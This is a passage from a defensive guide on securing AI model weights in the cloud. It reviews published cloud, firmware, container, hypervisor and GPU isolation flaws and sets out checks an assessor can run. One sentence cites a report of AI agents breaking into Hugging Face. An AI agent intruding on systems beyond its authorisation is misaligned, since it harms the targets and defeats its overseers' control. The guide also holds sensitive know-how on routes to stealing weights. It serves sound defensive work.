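**ChaosDB (2021).** In 2019, Microsoft added a notebook feature for exploring data to Cosmos DB, Azure's main database service. TechRadar's *Microsoft Azure security flaw left thousands of cloud databases vulnerable to hackers* reports that Microsoft switched the feature on for every Cosmos DB database in February 2021. A flaw in the feature let one customer obtain another's primary key, which gives full access to a database. Wiz's *ChaosDB* says the flaw exposed thousands of customers. Wiz's researchers also obtained internal keys that could manage the service itself, according to *ChaosDB explained*.

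Wiz found the flaw on 9 August and reported it three days later, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft Azure flaw exposed 'thousands' of customer databases*. Microsoft's *Update on vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook feature* (2021) says the company mitigated the flaw immediately and that no one, including the researchers, had used it to access customer data.

But fixing the flaw did not replace the exposed keys. IT Pro reported that Microsoft apparently could not change them itself, so customers had to. Microsoft notified customers whose keys the research might have affected. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2021-045* (2021) advised customers to check past activity and consider replacing primary keys with logins tied to named roles. That was good advice, because anyone who has a long-lived key can use it. A developer should look for such keys in its own map, including in services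 that hold only records about its models.

**CosmosEscape (2025–2026).** Four years later, Wiz found another way into Cosmos DB, which runs some customer queries as code inside a restricted environment. The restrictions were incomplete. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* explains that its researchers reached the gateway that handles queries for many customers, and through it obtained a key that could retrieve the primary key of any Cosmos DB account. The key worked in every region and also opened a directory that listed accounts by organisation, so an attacker could have picked a particular target.

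The flaw also exposed private accounts, because the gateway itself enforced the network restrictions. It may have reached further, since Microsoft's Entra ID login service stores data in Cosmos DB. A developer that has never rented a Cosmos DB database may therefore depend on one whenever an employee logs in through Entra ID. Wiz says that Microsoft's internal databases were potentially accessible, but does not say that it opened them.

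Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025. Microsoft blocked the entry point within two days but did not finish removing the platform-wide key until July 2026 (InfoQ, 2026). Microsoft reviewed its access logs and found no unauthorised activity apart from the research. During those eight months, an attacker who found another way to the gateway might still have been able to use the key. When a provider announces a fix, customers should ask whether it removed the underlying access or only blocked the known route to it.

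**The Entra ID actor-token flaw (2025).** CVE-2025-55241 is the most serious of these cases for model weights. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) gives it the maximum severity score of 10. When Microsoft's services contacted one another, they used undocumented "actor tokens" to act for users. An older interface to Entra ID accepted these tokens without properly checking which organisation they came from. Security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that a token from his own test organisation could make him an administrator in anyone else's, as he describes in *One Token to rule them all* (2025).

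The tokens lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them. They bypassed the rules that customers set on logins, so stricter settings would not have protected them. An attacker could have read the directory without leaving any record in the victim's logs. Changes usually left a record, but they would have looked like a genuine administrator's.

An Entra ID administrator can take control of the organisation's Azure subscriptions, including its storage. If a developer kept its weights in Azure, the attacker could have granted itself access and copied any that were not encrypted with a key held elsewhere. This would have required at least one change, which an alert developer might have noticed. The attacker would not have needed a password, and neither did Storm-0558, which had exploited a different failure to check tokens two years earlier.

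Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. In August, Microsoft stopped customers' applications from obtaining actor tokens for this interface. Customers could have learned of the flaw from a notice Microsoft published on 4 September, which The Stack called "bare-bones". Microsoft detected no abuse in its internal telemetry, but this is less reassuring than it would be for a service with full logs, because customers had no records of their own to check it against.

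**Google Cloud (2026).** *Pickle in the Middle*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a comparable problem in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models. The software library that customers use to upload models chose a predictable name for a storage bucket and did not check who owned it, so an outsider could hijack the upload and run code in the victim's serving system. Unit 42 focused on poisoned models, but an attacker who could intercept an upload could presumably also have kept a copy of the model. The flaw was in software that customers run themselves, so those with an old version of the library need to update it.

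A second flaw affected notebooks that run with a named employee's own permissions. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* (2026), an attacker at another organisation could steal the employee's credentials with little action by the victim. The Hacker News' *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts* (2026) reports that Unit 42 also found that Vertex AI gave one of its automatic accounts excessive permissions by default. The automatic account is less dramatic, but any developer can look for it today. Cloud services often create such accounts inside a customer's project, and the developer's staff may not remember agreeing to them.

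These examples show that the map needs to include systems the developer never chose. They aren't a basis for ranking the providers, because researchers choose which services to study, and a provider with few published flaws may have had less scrutiny.

### Designs that limit what operators can do

Providers have three main ways to restrict their own staff. They can build servers that give staff no way in, ask the customer to approve each access, or run a separate cloud for sensitive customers.

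AWS takes the first approach with Nitro, the system beneath its modern servers. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, AWS vice president Liguori says no operator can log in to a server or read the memory of a customer's machine. Staff do maintenance through a limited set of commands, none of which give access to customer data. Access to those commands always requires authorisation and is logged.

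NCC Group reviewed these claims in late 2022 and found no gaps in the design that would compromise them. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the work as an architecture review that AWS commissioned and that focused on specific claims. The review is therefore good evidence that AWS designed the restrictions properly, but weaker evidence that every server follows the design. It also predates Project Rainier, so a developer that rents newer machines should ask what has changed and whether anyone outside AWS has checked the changes.

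The claims about Nitro cover the server, its local disks, encrypted network disks and encrypted traffic. They don't cover the identity system, S3 or the network controls, which are shared with other customers. They also depend heavily on the service that deploys Nitro's software. No employee can install code directly on a server, but the people who control what that service signs and releases could change the restrictions on every other employee. An assessor should ask how many people must approve a release and whether one compromised account could impersonate several approvers.

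Google and Microsoft offer the second approach. Google's Access Transparency gives customers a log of certain actions that its staff take on their data, and Access Approval lets customers refuse access in advance. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox requires the customer's approval when an engineer needs the customer's data to solve a support case. Both companies make exceptions, for instance in some emergencies, and the schemes don't cover every service.

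An approval scheme helps protect against curious or careless employees, and its log gives the developer something to investigate. However, the underlying systems are still shared, and the scheme relies on them to send each request for approval. Someone who forges a token or exploits a flaw in a shared gateway bypasses the approval process. These schemes are therefore a weaker defence than a server with no operator access, though they may cover services that such a server does not.

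Moving to another ordinary region does little to separate a developer from the provider's other customers. The CosmosEscape key worked across all of them. Government and sovereign clouds separate some of the identity and management systems, and may restrict who can operate them. Mollema thought his attack was unlikely to cross from Microsoft's public cloud into a national one, because the national clouds have their own token signing keys, but he could not test this. He also thought the attack would probably have worked between customers within the same national cloud.

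A separate cloud may still run the provider's standard software, so the same flaw can exist there and in the provider's main cloud. It may also depend on the same engineers for updates and repairs, as the US Department of Defense discovered with Microsoft's support staff in China. Other government or regulated customers share the separate cloud, and some of them are attractive targets themselves.

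Such a cloud may not have enough of the latest chips to train a frontier model, and a developer with users around the world also has to serve the model from elsewhere. It could be a good place to keep the master copy of finished weights, which needs storage but little computing power. Before paying for one, the developer should ask whether the cloud has its own signing keys, key management service and deployment pipeline, and whether an administrator in the main cloud can change any of them.

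## Checking firmware and management hardware on dedicated servers

A developer that rents whole servers, often called bare-metal servers, doesn't share a hypervisor with other tenants. But an earlier customer may have had full control of the same server. Wiping the disks doesn't remove any changes that customer made to the firmware, the software stored in the server's chips. The provider also keeps its own connection to the server through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small management computer that runs independently of the operating system.

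### What each component can reach

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory, storage and user accounts, and it keeps running while the server is switched off. According to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a single login to a BMC can give someone the server's screen, keyboard and power switch, control over what the server boots from, and the ability to update its firmware. HD Moore co-founded the network security company runZero and has studied BMCs since 2013.

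Whether a BMC can read the server's memory depends on the hardware. In 2019, researchers showed that the BMCs in some HPE and Dell servers could read main memory without the operating system detecting it. The HPE controller could read only 16 megabytes, a tiny fraction of a two-terabyte AI model but enough to hold a decryption key. The researchers used this access to recover keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. Moore found reading memory harder on newer Supermicro hardware, where the server's IOMMU, which limits the memory attached devices can reach, can block it.

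Weights in use are mostly in GPU memory, which this research did not cover. However, an intruder who controls the BMC could restart the server with altered software and take over the operating system, which can read the weights once the model is loaded again. A restart would interrupt the developer's job, but hardware fails so often in a large cluster that the interruption might look routine.

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system. Providers use DPUs to run a rented server's networking and storage separately from the customer's software. Altered firmware on a DPU could copy or redirect any data the server had not already encrypted. In many training clusters, the network cards also read GPU memory directly to speed up communication between servers. A compromised card could therefore have more direct access to the weights than a compromised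 BMC. This is an inference from how the cards work, not from a reported attack.

GPU firmware starts and manages the chip at a level below the driver that the developer installs. In principle, altered GPU firmware could read anything in GPU memory. Manufacturers sign the firmware to prevent this, so an attacker would need the signing key or a flaw in the signature check. GPU systems also have management controllers that need their own updates. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) covers the BMC and another controller, the HMC, in the company's DGX and HGX systems.

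An attacker can also use one of these components to attack another. GPUs and network cards share an internal management connection with the BMC, and Moore found that this connection does not authenticate them. An assessor who checks only the BMC could miss a compromised card that can attack it.

### Cloudborne at IBM

The firmware security company Eclypsium tested whether a change to BMC firmware would survive when a server passed from one customer to the next. It rented a server from SoftLayer, IBM's bare-metal service, changed a single bit in a comment in the BMC firmware, added a BMC account and returned the machine. It then rented servers through a different account until it got the same one back, which it recognised by its serial number.

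IBM had deleted the extra account but had not replaced the firmware, cleared the BMC's logs or changed its root password. A malicious customer could have left altered firmware for the next customer or read records of what the previous customer did. Eclypsium called the weakness Cloudborne and said it was common to many providers.

Eclypsium first told IBM about the vulnerability in September 2018. IBM responded publicly on 25 February 2019, in an advisory that Symmetrical Data Security's *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019) reposts. IBM said it now re-flashed every BMC with a clean copy of its firmware between customers, erased the logs, set new passwords and gave each client a separate BMC network. According to Tech Monitor, Eclypsium said it still had unauthorised access the following morning. The fix may not have reached every server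 by then, so an assessor should ask when a provider finished such a change, as well as when it announced it.

SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component* reported that IBM rated the flaw as low severity, citing the BMC's limited processing power and memory. Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10 because a BMC has more power over the server than the operating system does. Eclypsium's rating is more appropriate for a developer protecting weights. A slow BMC would be poorly suited to copying terabytes, but an attacker could still use it to steal a key or take over the operating system.

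### The AMI flaw that attackers exploited

Many server makers buy their BMC software from the American company AMI. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC software that let an attacker take control of a BMC over the network without logging in. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives the flaw's severity as 10 out of 10.

CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The flaw's entry in the US vulnerability database (NVD, *CVE-2024-54085*) lists a deadline of 16 July to apply the vendor's fix or, if there was none, stop using the product.

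The fix had to pass from AMI to each server maker, and then to whoever ran the servers. *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* names AMD, Nvidia and Supermicro among the makers that use the affected product line, and reports that not all makers had patched their products. On a rented server, the provider normally has to install the update, so the developer depends on the server maker and the provider as well as AMI.

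Nobody has published details of the attacks. Eclypsium suspected Chinese espionage groups because of their history with firmware, but that is a guess about motive and ability. CISA's listing shows that someone used the flaw successfully, but not whether any victim was a cloud provider.

### Supermicro's repeated fixes

Supermicro's servers are common in GPU clusters. In January 2025, the company patched a flaw, found by an NVIDIA researcher, that allowed someone with administrator access to a baseboard management controller (BMC) to install altered firmware. That September, *Broken Trust*, by Anton Ivanov (2025) of the firmware security company Binarly, showed that the patch did not fully work and described a similar flaw on other boards.

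One of the boards Ivanov examined had a hardware root of trust, a protected starting point that should let only approved firmware run. But it checked only the first program to start, so altered software that loaded later still ran. He could also replace the firmware with an older version.

Supermicro released new firmware and said it had no evidence of attacks, according to heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards*. In January 2026 it disclosed two more flaws that could let an attacker install modified firmware, as Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC safety instructions January 2026* explains. A provider that had installed every fix by the end of 2025 had to update its affected boards again, and some of those boards needed a transitional firmware version first.

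An attacker needs administrator access to use the flaws Ivanov described, but this access may be easier to get than that requirement suggests. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet. Two-thirds gave out data that an attacker could use to try to work out a password. At a US company that rents out bare-metal GPU servers and permits such testing, Lava recovered the factory passwords of two BMCs. Lava went no further and reported the problem the same day, and the company closed the exposure.

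Both servers used the X13DEM board, which Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* lists as affected by one of the September 2025 flaws. If the GPU company had not installed the fix for it, an intruder with the factory password could have planted firmware that survived into the next rental.

Some providers look for these flaws themselves. Supermicro credits the red team at CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, with finding a flaw that could permanently compromise the BMC. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-3820* (2026) gives June as the flaw's publication date. An assessor can ask other providers whether they test their BMCs for such flaws, and what they found.

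### Shared code and the provider's own tools

In August 2026, Moore presented 123 flaws in management devices, many of them BMCs. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* described the flaws as largely unpatched. Several affect OpenBMC, an open-source project. Its code runs on Supermicro's newest servers and NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs, and Google and other hyperscalers also use it. One of the OpenBMC flaws lets an attacker log in as any user. In September, runZero disclosed these flaws in the post *Lights Out* (todb, 2026).

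Moore also surveyed 130,448 management devices on the internal networks of runZero's customers. An intruder on the network could take over 8% of them without a password using previously known flaws, and 29% once the new flaws are included. These were ordinary corporate networks, so the figures do not show how exposed an AI cluster is. Hyperscalers also adapt OpenBMC for their own machines, and may have switched off the affected login method or isolated it. A developer should ask its provider which of the published flaws apply and when it fixed them.

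Attackers can also get in through the software a provider uses to prepare servers. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, an open-source tool for setting up bare-metal servers. A user with permission to install software on a server could also send commands to its BMC. Updating only the BMC firmware would not fix this, because the flaw is in Ironic.

None of these reports describe a theft of model weights through a BMC or altered firmware. That offers limited reassurance, because most security software runs in the operating system and cannot detect what happens beneath it. The operators of large AI clusters also disclose little about how they manage their BMCs, such as how many employees can log in to one or whether a single account can reach the whole cluster.

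### What a customer can verify

There are five main checks. Measured boot, listed in the table, makes the server record a fingerprint of each program as it starts and usually store it in a security chip called a TPM. The fingerprints can also support the attestation of confidential machines.

| Check | What it should prevent | What the customer can verify | What it must take on the provider's word |
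|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware root of trust | Altered firmware running at startup | Whether the maker lists the feature for that model | That it is switched on, and how much of the startup it covers |
| Measured boot | Unnoticed changes to the server's startup software | The fingerprints, if the provider allows access to the TPM and supplies the expected values | The state of any firmware that the record leaves out |
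| Re-flashing between tenants | Firmware left behind by an earlier customer | Very little without a special test | That it covers every component and cannot be faked by the old firmware |
| Separate management network | Outsiders or other tenants reaching the BMC | That its own servers and the public internet cannot reach the BMC | Which staff and systems can reach it from the provider's side |
| Signed firmware inventory | Old or unexpected versions | The signature, and the versions against the makers' bulletins | That the list matches what the chips are running |

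Measured boot gives the developer the most direct evidence, but it usually covers the main server and not the BMC. Supermicro lists a TPM for the BMC as a separate feature. The BMC could be compromised even if the startup record is perfect, so the developer should ask which components the record includes.

Re-flashing works only if the process doesn't rely on the firmware being replaced. iLOBleed, malicious firmware that researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021, faked upgrades and stayed in place. The provider should write to the chip by a separate route, then read the contents back to check them. The version number a BMC reports is weak evidence, even in a signed inventory, because malicious firmware can report a false one.

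A customer could repeat Eclypsium's test by harmlessly marking a server, returning it and checking it again, but only if the provider permits the test and agrees to give back the same machine. A developer with a large cluster could instead ask an independent laboratory to read the firmware chips from a random sample of servers. If 59 servers are all clean, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the cluster has altered firmware. Such a sample would probably reveal a provider that had skipped re-flashing altogether, but it could easily miss a single compromised server.

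The management network is easier to test. The developer can check from its own servers whether it can reach any BMC, including those of its neighbours. Moore recommends a dedicated network port for each BMC, because a shared port puts the BMC behind access rules written for the server. He also advises disabling the internal channel that lets the operating system command the BMC without a password. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over the developer's operating system could use that channel to plant firmware that survives reinstalling the system.

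On a bare-metal server, the developer can also check the IOMMU setting directly. Operators sometimes relax this protection to speed up transfers between GPUs and network cards, so the assessor should look at the running machines as well as the design documents.

When a developer keeps a cluster for several years, the servers rarely pass between tenants, but the provider will replace many failed parts. A replacement GPU or network card may have come from another customer's server. The developer should therefore ask the provider to re-flash and record every part before it enters the cluster, including parts that come back from repair.

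## Testing the isolation between tenants on shared machines

A secondhand part is a risk because of whoever used it before. Other customers may also share a server with the developer at the same time, and then only software and the processor's safeguards keep them away from the weights.

### When weights share a machine with strangers

The largest models rarely share a GPU server with another customer's workload. A server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least two of these servers and leaves little room for another customer. Developers also usually rent whole servers for training.

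Sharing is more likely in these cases:

- A smaller model may need only one or two of a server's eight GPUs, and the provider can rent the rest to someone else.
- On a managed model service, the provider chooses the machine, and the developer may not learn who else is using it.
- Fine-tuning platforms let customers adapt a model with their own data and sometimes their own code, which may run close to the original weights.
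- A developer may run its own customers' code, for instance when its model writes and tests programs for them. The developer is then in the provider's position and has to keep these customers apart itself.

A developer with a dedicated GPU cluster can still be exposed if it runs its key service, login gateway or monitoring on ordinary virtual machines that share a server with other customers. Those machines contain keys and passwords that give access to the weights, even though they don't contain the weights themselves.

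Isolation can fail completely or only leak. In a full escape, the attacker's code breaks out of its allotted space and runs on the host, where it may read files and memory at full speed. With a side channel, the attacker stays inside that space and infers other tenants' data from its effects on the shared hardware, such as changes in how long a memory access takes.

### Containers

A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a limited view of the machine. All containers on a machine share one operating system kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices. Sharing a kernel lets containers start quickly and use few resources, but a flaw in the kernel or in a privileged tool that sets up the containers can expose the whole machine.

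Wiz investigated several companies that run AI models for others, including Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP. It found that they tended to run customers' models as containers in shared environments, where applications from different customers used the same GPU.

In 2024, Wiz researchers showed how one customer of Hugging Face, Replicate or SAP could reach another's data. At Hugging Face, they uploaded a model that ran their own code when the service loaded it, then obtained wider permissions on the cluster, which could have given them access to other customers' models. At Replicate, they reached a shared queue that carried customers' prompts and results. At SAP, they used an ordinary training job to gain administrator rights over the cluster and access to other customers' files. All three companies fixed the flaws. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* also names DigitalOcean as a service where similar flaws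 gave access to customers' data.

The researchers also wanted to know whether a shared GPU could itself reveal another customer's model. They set that question aside when they found an easier way in through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the standard software for giving containers access to a GPU.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) describes the first toolkit flaw, CVE-2024-0132, as a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability, meaning that something could change after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. A malicious container could exploit this gap to reach the host's files and then take over the machine. Wiz warned that on a shared service, the attacker could then use the host's credentials against the provider's control systems. Wiz's researchers reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released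 a fix on 26 September.

Researchers at the security company Wiz reported CVE-2025-23266 in May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin. The flaw is in NVIDIA software that prepares containers, and it could let an attacker run code with elevated permissions, according to INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, which rates its severity 9 out of 10. A malicious customer could take full control of the host and steal the models of every other customer on it. Wiz called the attack "stunningly simple". NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July.

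Wiz's posts report no real attacks that used either flaw. But two complete escapes through the same tool in less than a year are a good reason to expect more. OpenAI's August 2026 report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face suggests that attackers may not need specialists to find such escapes.

Renting the whole machine removes the risk from malicious tenants, but an attacker can still exploit these flaws if an employee runs a container image (the package from which a container starts) from an untrusted source. According to Wiz (2024), AWS said that the first flaw affected its managed Kubernetes service, EKS, and released an updated machine image. Customers that manage their own EKS machines have to move them to the new image to get the fix. For CVE-2025-23266, the assessor should check that every GPU host runs version 1.17.8 or later of the toolkit, and check NVIDIA's bulletins for anything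 newer.

Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and that a shared service needs at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Wiz sells cloud security products, so it has an interest in drawing attention to such flaws, but its own break-ins support the conclusion.

### Hypervisors

Each virtual machine has its own operating system kernel, and the processor helps the hypervisor keep virtual machines apart. An attacker inside a virtual machine can attack much less of the host's software than one inside a container.

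Researchers have published few full escapes from the hypervisors that large clouds use. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero, described one in KVM, the Linux hypervisor that almost all large providers except Azure then used. To his knowledge, it was the first public escape that used a flaw in KVM itself rather than in the programs around it. The flaw affected only AMD processors and had been exploitable for about five months, so he thought most real systems should be safe.

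KVM still has flaws. Google Cloud's *GCP-2026-052* (2026), published on 7 August, disclosed one in how KVM manages memory on Intel and AMD processors. Google told customers of its managed virtual machines that they did not need to do anything, which means they have to trust that Google repaired the flaw.

Researchers find side channels in processors more regularly. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions come next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in its caches, the small, fast memories close to each core. Since researchers disclosed the first of these flaws in 2018, chip makers and software developers have blocked many ways of reading the traces. Most companies can also keep strangers' code off their machines, but a cloud provider can't, because its business, as researchers told CyberScoop, is "to provide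 remote code execution as a service".

Two attacks from 2025 target the isolation of virtual machines. VMScape, developed by researchers at ETH Zurich, exploits incomplete separation between a virtual machine and its host in the processor's branch predictor, which guesses which instructions will run next. L1TF Reloaded combines two flaws known since 2018. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues demonstrated it on commercial clouds.

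| | VMScape | L1TF Reloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Test platform | An AMD Zen 4 processor with standard KVM software | Google N1 and AWS C5 servers in the providers' production clouds, and a local server |
| Leak rate | 32 bytes a second | About 1 byte a second |
| Data exposed | Memory of the host program that serves the attacker's own virtual machine | On Google, other virtual machines' memory; on AWS, only non-sensitive host data |
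| Time to steal a key | About 18 minutes | 14.2 hours on average |
| Response | Linux developers released a fix, and providers installed it | Google and AWS installed a fix; Google added another layer of isolation |

The VMScape rate and time come from SecurityWeek's *VMScape*. SC Media's *Cloud secrets exposed by CPU-targeting VMScape attack* gives a shorter time of under 13 minutes and a success rate of 43%. With either set of figures, an attacker could try repeatedly in an afternoon.

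The VMScape researchers took a disk encryption key from QEMU, the host program that supplies a virtual machine with its disks and other devices. They did not read another customer's virtual machine. The attack would endanger a developer if the provider kept a secret in QEMU that also gave access to the developer's data or systems. The provider IONOS Cloud said the risk extended to data in other virtual machines, and that it had patched its products without customers having to act. Wiz reports that Google Cloud also issued a bulletin.

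The lists of vulnerable processors differ too. IONOS names AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake and older processors. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page also includes some newer Intel ones, from Alder Lake onwards. An assessor should use the longer list.

L1TF Reloaded is the more serious of the two for a cloud customer. It combines two old flaws that providers had made hard to exploit alone, without removing their causes. One makes the hypervisor load another customer's data into a cache, and the other lets the attacker read it there. VUSec, the research group behind the work, explains that an attacker on Google's cloud could identify the other virtual machines on the server and the programs they were running. The attack then took a web server's private key, which would let a thief impersonate the website.

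The attack succeeded in 25 of 28 runs on a mostly idle Google server. When the researchers added virtual machines that kept the memory, disks and network busy, it succeeded in all ten runs and took 15.2 hours on average. Neither Google's nor AWS's monitoring detected anything during several months of experiments. A provider's statement that it has seen no sign of such an attack is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

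The researchers attacked only their own virtual machines, on servers they had rented in full and with the providers' permission. Google and AWS confirmed that their shared servers use the same hardware and software, so the result should hold for those too. Google agreed that the attack had posed a direct threat to its customers and paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had ever given.

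AWS did better because its hypervisor normally cannot address customers' memory, and the attack can only make the hypervisor load memory it can address. Saidi's *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* says that customers' guest data on AWS's Nitro servers is not at risk. Hertogh and colleagues confirmed that the main route to that data was closed, but did not check whether traces remained elsewhere, such as in the buffers that carry data to and from devices. AWS did not tell them exactly which memory it keeps out of the hypervisor's reach.

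Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes formal verification of the AWS hypervisor, which means proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of escape, but it usually assumes that the processor behaves as documented, and side channels break that assumption.

The original L1TF flaw affects Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation. Hertogh and colleagues found that 4 of AWS's 10 general-purpose Intel machine types and 4 of Google's 20 Intel types might run on vulnerable chips. A developer can easily avoid this flaw by choosing a newer type, but that won't prevent every attack of this kind, since VMScape worked on a fairly recent AMD chip.

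### GPUs

When customers share a GPU, they either take turns on the whole chip or each get a fixed part of it. The driver and the chip must prevent customers from accessing each other's data and clear any memory before reassigning it to another customer.

LeftoverLocals, a GPU flaw that the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in memory. Some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination had the flaw because they did not clear a small working memory between programs. On one AMD card, it leaked about 181 megabytes for each query to a model with seven billion parameters. The researchers used the data to reconstruct the model's answers, not to copy its weights. NVIDIA's chips were not affected.

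More recent attacks did work on NVIDIA hardware. In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto presented GPUHammer, which changes bits in another user's data by repeatedly accessing nearby memory on an NVIDIA A6000. A single changed bit cut the accuracy of an image recognition model from 80% to 0.1%. The attack damages weights but does not reveal them. NVIDIA recommended enabling error-correcting memory to prevent it. *NVBleed*, also from 2025, showed that traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA's GPUs, can reveal which application another user is running.

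None of these attacks copied a model out of a data-centre GPU. That is only mildly reassuring, because GPU security is a younger field than CPU security and NVIDIA publishes little about how its chips work inside. The amount of data that LeftoverLocals leaked also suggests that a GPU flaw could leak data far faster than the CPU side channels.

### What an attacker could steal at these speeds

The time needed to copy data through a leak is the size of the data divided by the leak rate. At VMScape's 32 bytes per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 2,000 years. The table compares this with the times for L1TF Reloaded and for a full escape in which the attacker can send data out at 10 gigabits per second.

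| Target | Size | At 1 byte a second | At 32 bytes a second | Full escape at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | 32 seconds | 1 second | Almost instant |
| A small file of fine-tuning changes | 100 megabytes | 3 years | 36 days | Under a second |
| A large model | 2 terabytes | 63,000 years | 2,000 years | 27 minutes |

These times underestimate how long the side channels would take, because they leave out errors and the search for the data. On Google's cloud, reading the 256 bytes needed to rebuild the web server's key took about 24 minutes, compared with just over four minutes in theory. In addition, the published attacks read main memory, while a running model's weights are mostly in GPU memory.

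An attacker might speed up the copying by reading a different part of the model on each of many servers. With 1,000 virtual machines, each sharing a server with a copy of the same weights, it would take two years instead of 2,000. Finishing in a month from a single server would require a leak about 24,000 times as fast as VMScape. Copying a large model through a processor side channel is therefore not a realistic threat at present, though a patient attacker might find a small fine-tuning file worth copying this way.

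Keys are small enough that even a slow leak can expose them. An attacker who steals the key to an encrypted checkpoint in the cloud, and can also get at the file, no longer needs the side channel. They can download the checkpoint at normal network speed and decrypt it elsewhere. A stolen storage password can be just as useful if the provider's service decrypts the file automatically. Attackers can steal some keys without a flaw in the hypervisor. Torrellas (2024) describes a cache attack between customers of Google Cloud Run, a service for running small programs, against software that signs data with a secret key.

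Changing keys frequently helps less than the 14-hour average suggests. In the tests on Google, over 13 of those hours went to working out the server's layout and locating the victim's virtual machine. Finding the web server's program and reading its key took only about 40 minutes. An attacker who had already located the virtual machine might be able to steal a password that changes every hour and still have some time to use it. Periodically moving the virtual machine to another server would probably hinder the attacker more, because they would have to find it again and rent space on the same server.

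A new decryption key also does nothing for an encrypted file that the attacker has already copied.

### Choosing where the weights run

A developer can keep strangers off the machine or put a stronger barrier between them and the weights.

| Placement | What it does | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare-metal server | Gives the developer the whole server without a shared hypervisor | The full server, plus the work of running it | Firmware, and services shared across the cloud |
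| Dedicated host | Runs only the developer's virtual machines on the server | The full server, including idle capacity | An intruder in one of those machines can attack the others |
| Virtual machine around each customer's containers | Confines a container escape to one customer | Extra memory, slower starts and more systems to maintain | Hypervisor escapes and side channels |
| Partitioned GPU | Gives each customer separate GPU memory and computing units | Idle capacity when a job doesn't fill its part | Flaws in the shared chip and driver; the rest of the server needs its own barrier |
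| Containers taking turns on one GPU | Relies on the kernel and the driver to separate customers | The least | One container escape can expose everyone on the host |

For a small model, a dedicated host can cost several times as much as shared hardware. If the model needs two GPUs and the server has eight, the developer pays for four times what it uses, unless it can fill the other six with its own work. For a large model that occupies the whole server, the extra cost may be small.

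Dedicated hosts limit the damage from undiscovered flaws. In March 2025, VMware disclosed several flaws in its hypervisor. Google Cloud said in its *Security bulletins* that each customer of its VMware service had its own physical servers, so an attack using these flaws could affect only virtual machines in that customer's private cloud. Flaws in the provider's control plane can still expose one customer to another, as CosmosEscape did.

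RAND's SL3 rule against sharing such machines with other organisations is worth adopting at lower levels too, starting with the key service. The key service is the best target for an attack that leaks data slowly, and it needs so little computing power that giving it a whole server costs very little compared with a GPU cluster.

A developer that runs its customers' code should put each customer in a separate virtual machine and keep the weights on other servers. The customers' code can then send requests to the model over the network. Partitioned GPUs are a reasonable way to share capacity among the developer's own teams. But they leave everyone on the same chip, so they are safe enough for strangers to share only if the developer could accept the theft of the models on them.

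### Tests an assessor can run

The assessor should first list every machine that handles weights, decryption keys or storage passwords, including the small ones. For each machine, the provider should state in writing whether other customers can run code on it. "Dedicated" may refer to a customer's virtual machine, its GPU or the entire server, so the provider should specify which.

Some of the checks depend on who runs the hypervisor. Linux reports whether a machine is vulnerable to VMScape and whether the fix is active, so a developer with a bare-metal server can look this up directly. According to the Linux kernel documentation, Linux does not apply the check or the fix inside a virtual machine, so a developer who rents one has to ask the provider for the processor model and the date it patched the host.

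A developer can also pay specialists to attack the isolation, and the Dutch tests are a safe model for this. With the provider's agreement, the testers rent a dedicated host, put an attacking and a victim virtual machine on it, and plant a harmless secret in the victim for the attacker to find. For containers, they can do the same with two customer accounts on the developer's own platform. The test should use the same processor type, software versions and settings as the machines that hold the weights, and the developer should repeat it when any of these change.

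## Keeping weights unreadable to the provider

Strong isolation keeps other tenants away from the weights, but the provider runs that isolation. A developer that has decided not to trust some or all of the provider's staff can ask whether each control would still work if the provider's own systems were hostile.

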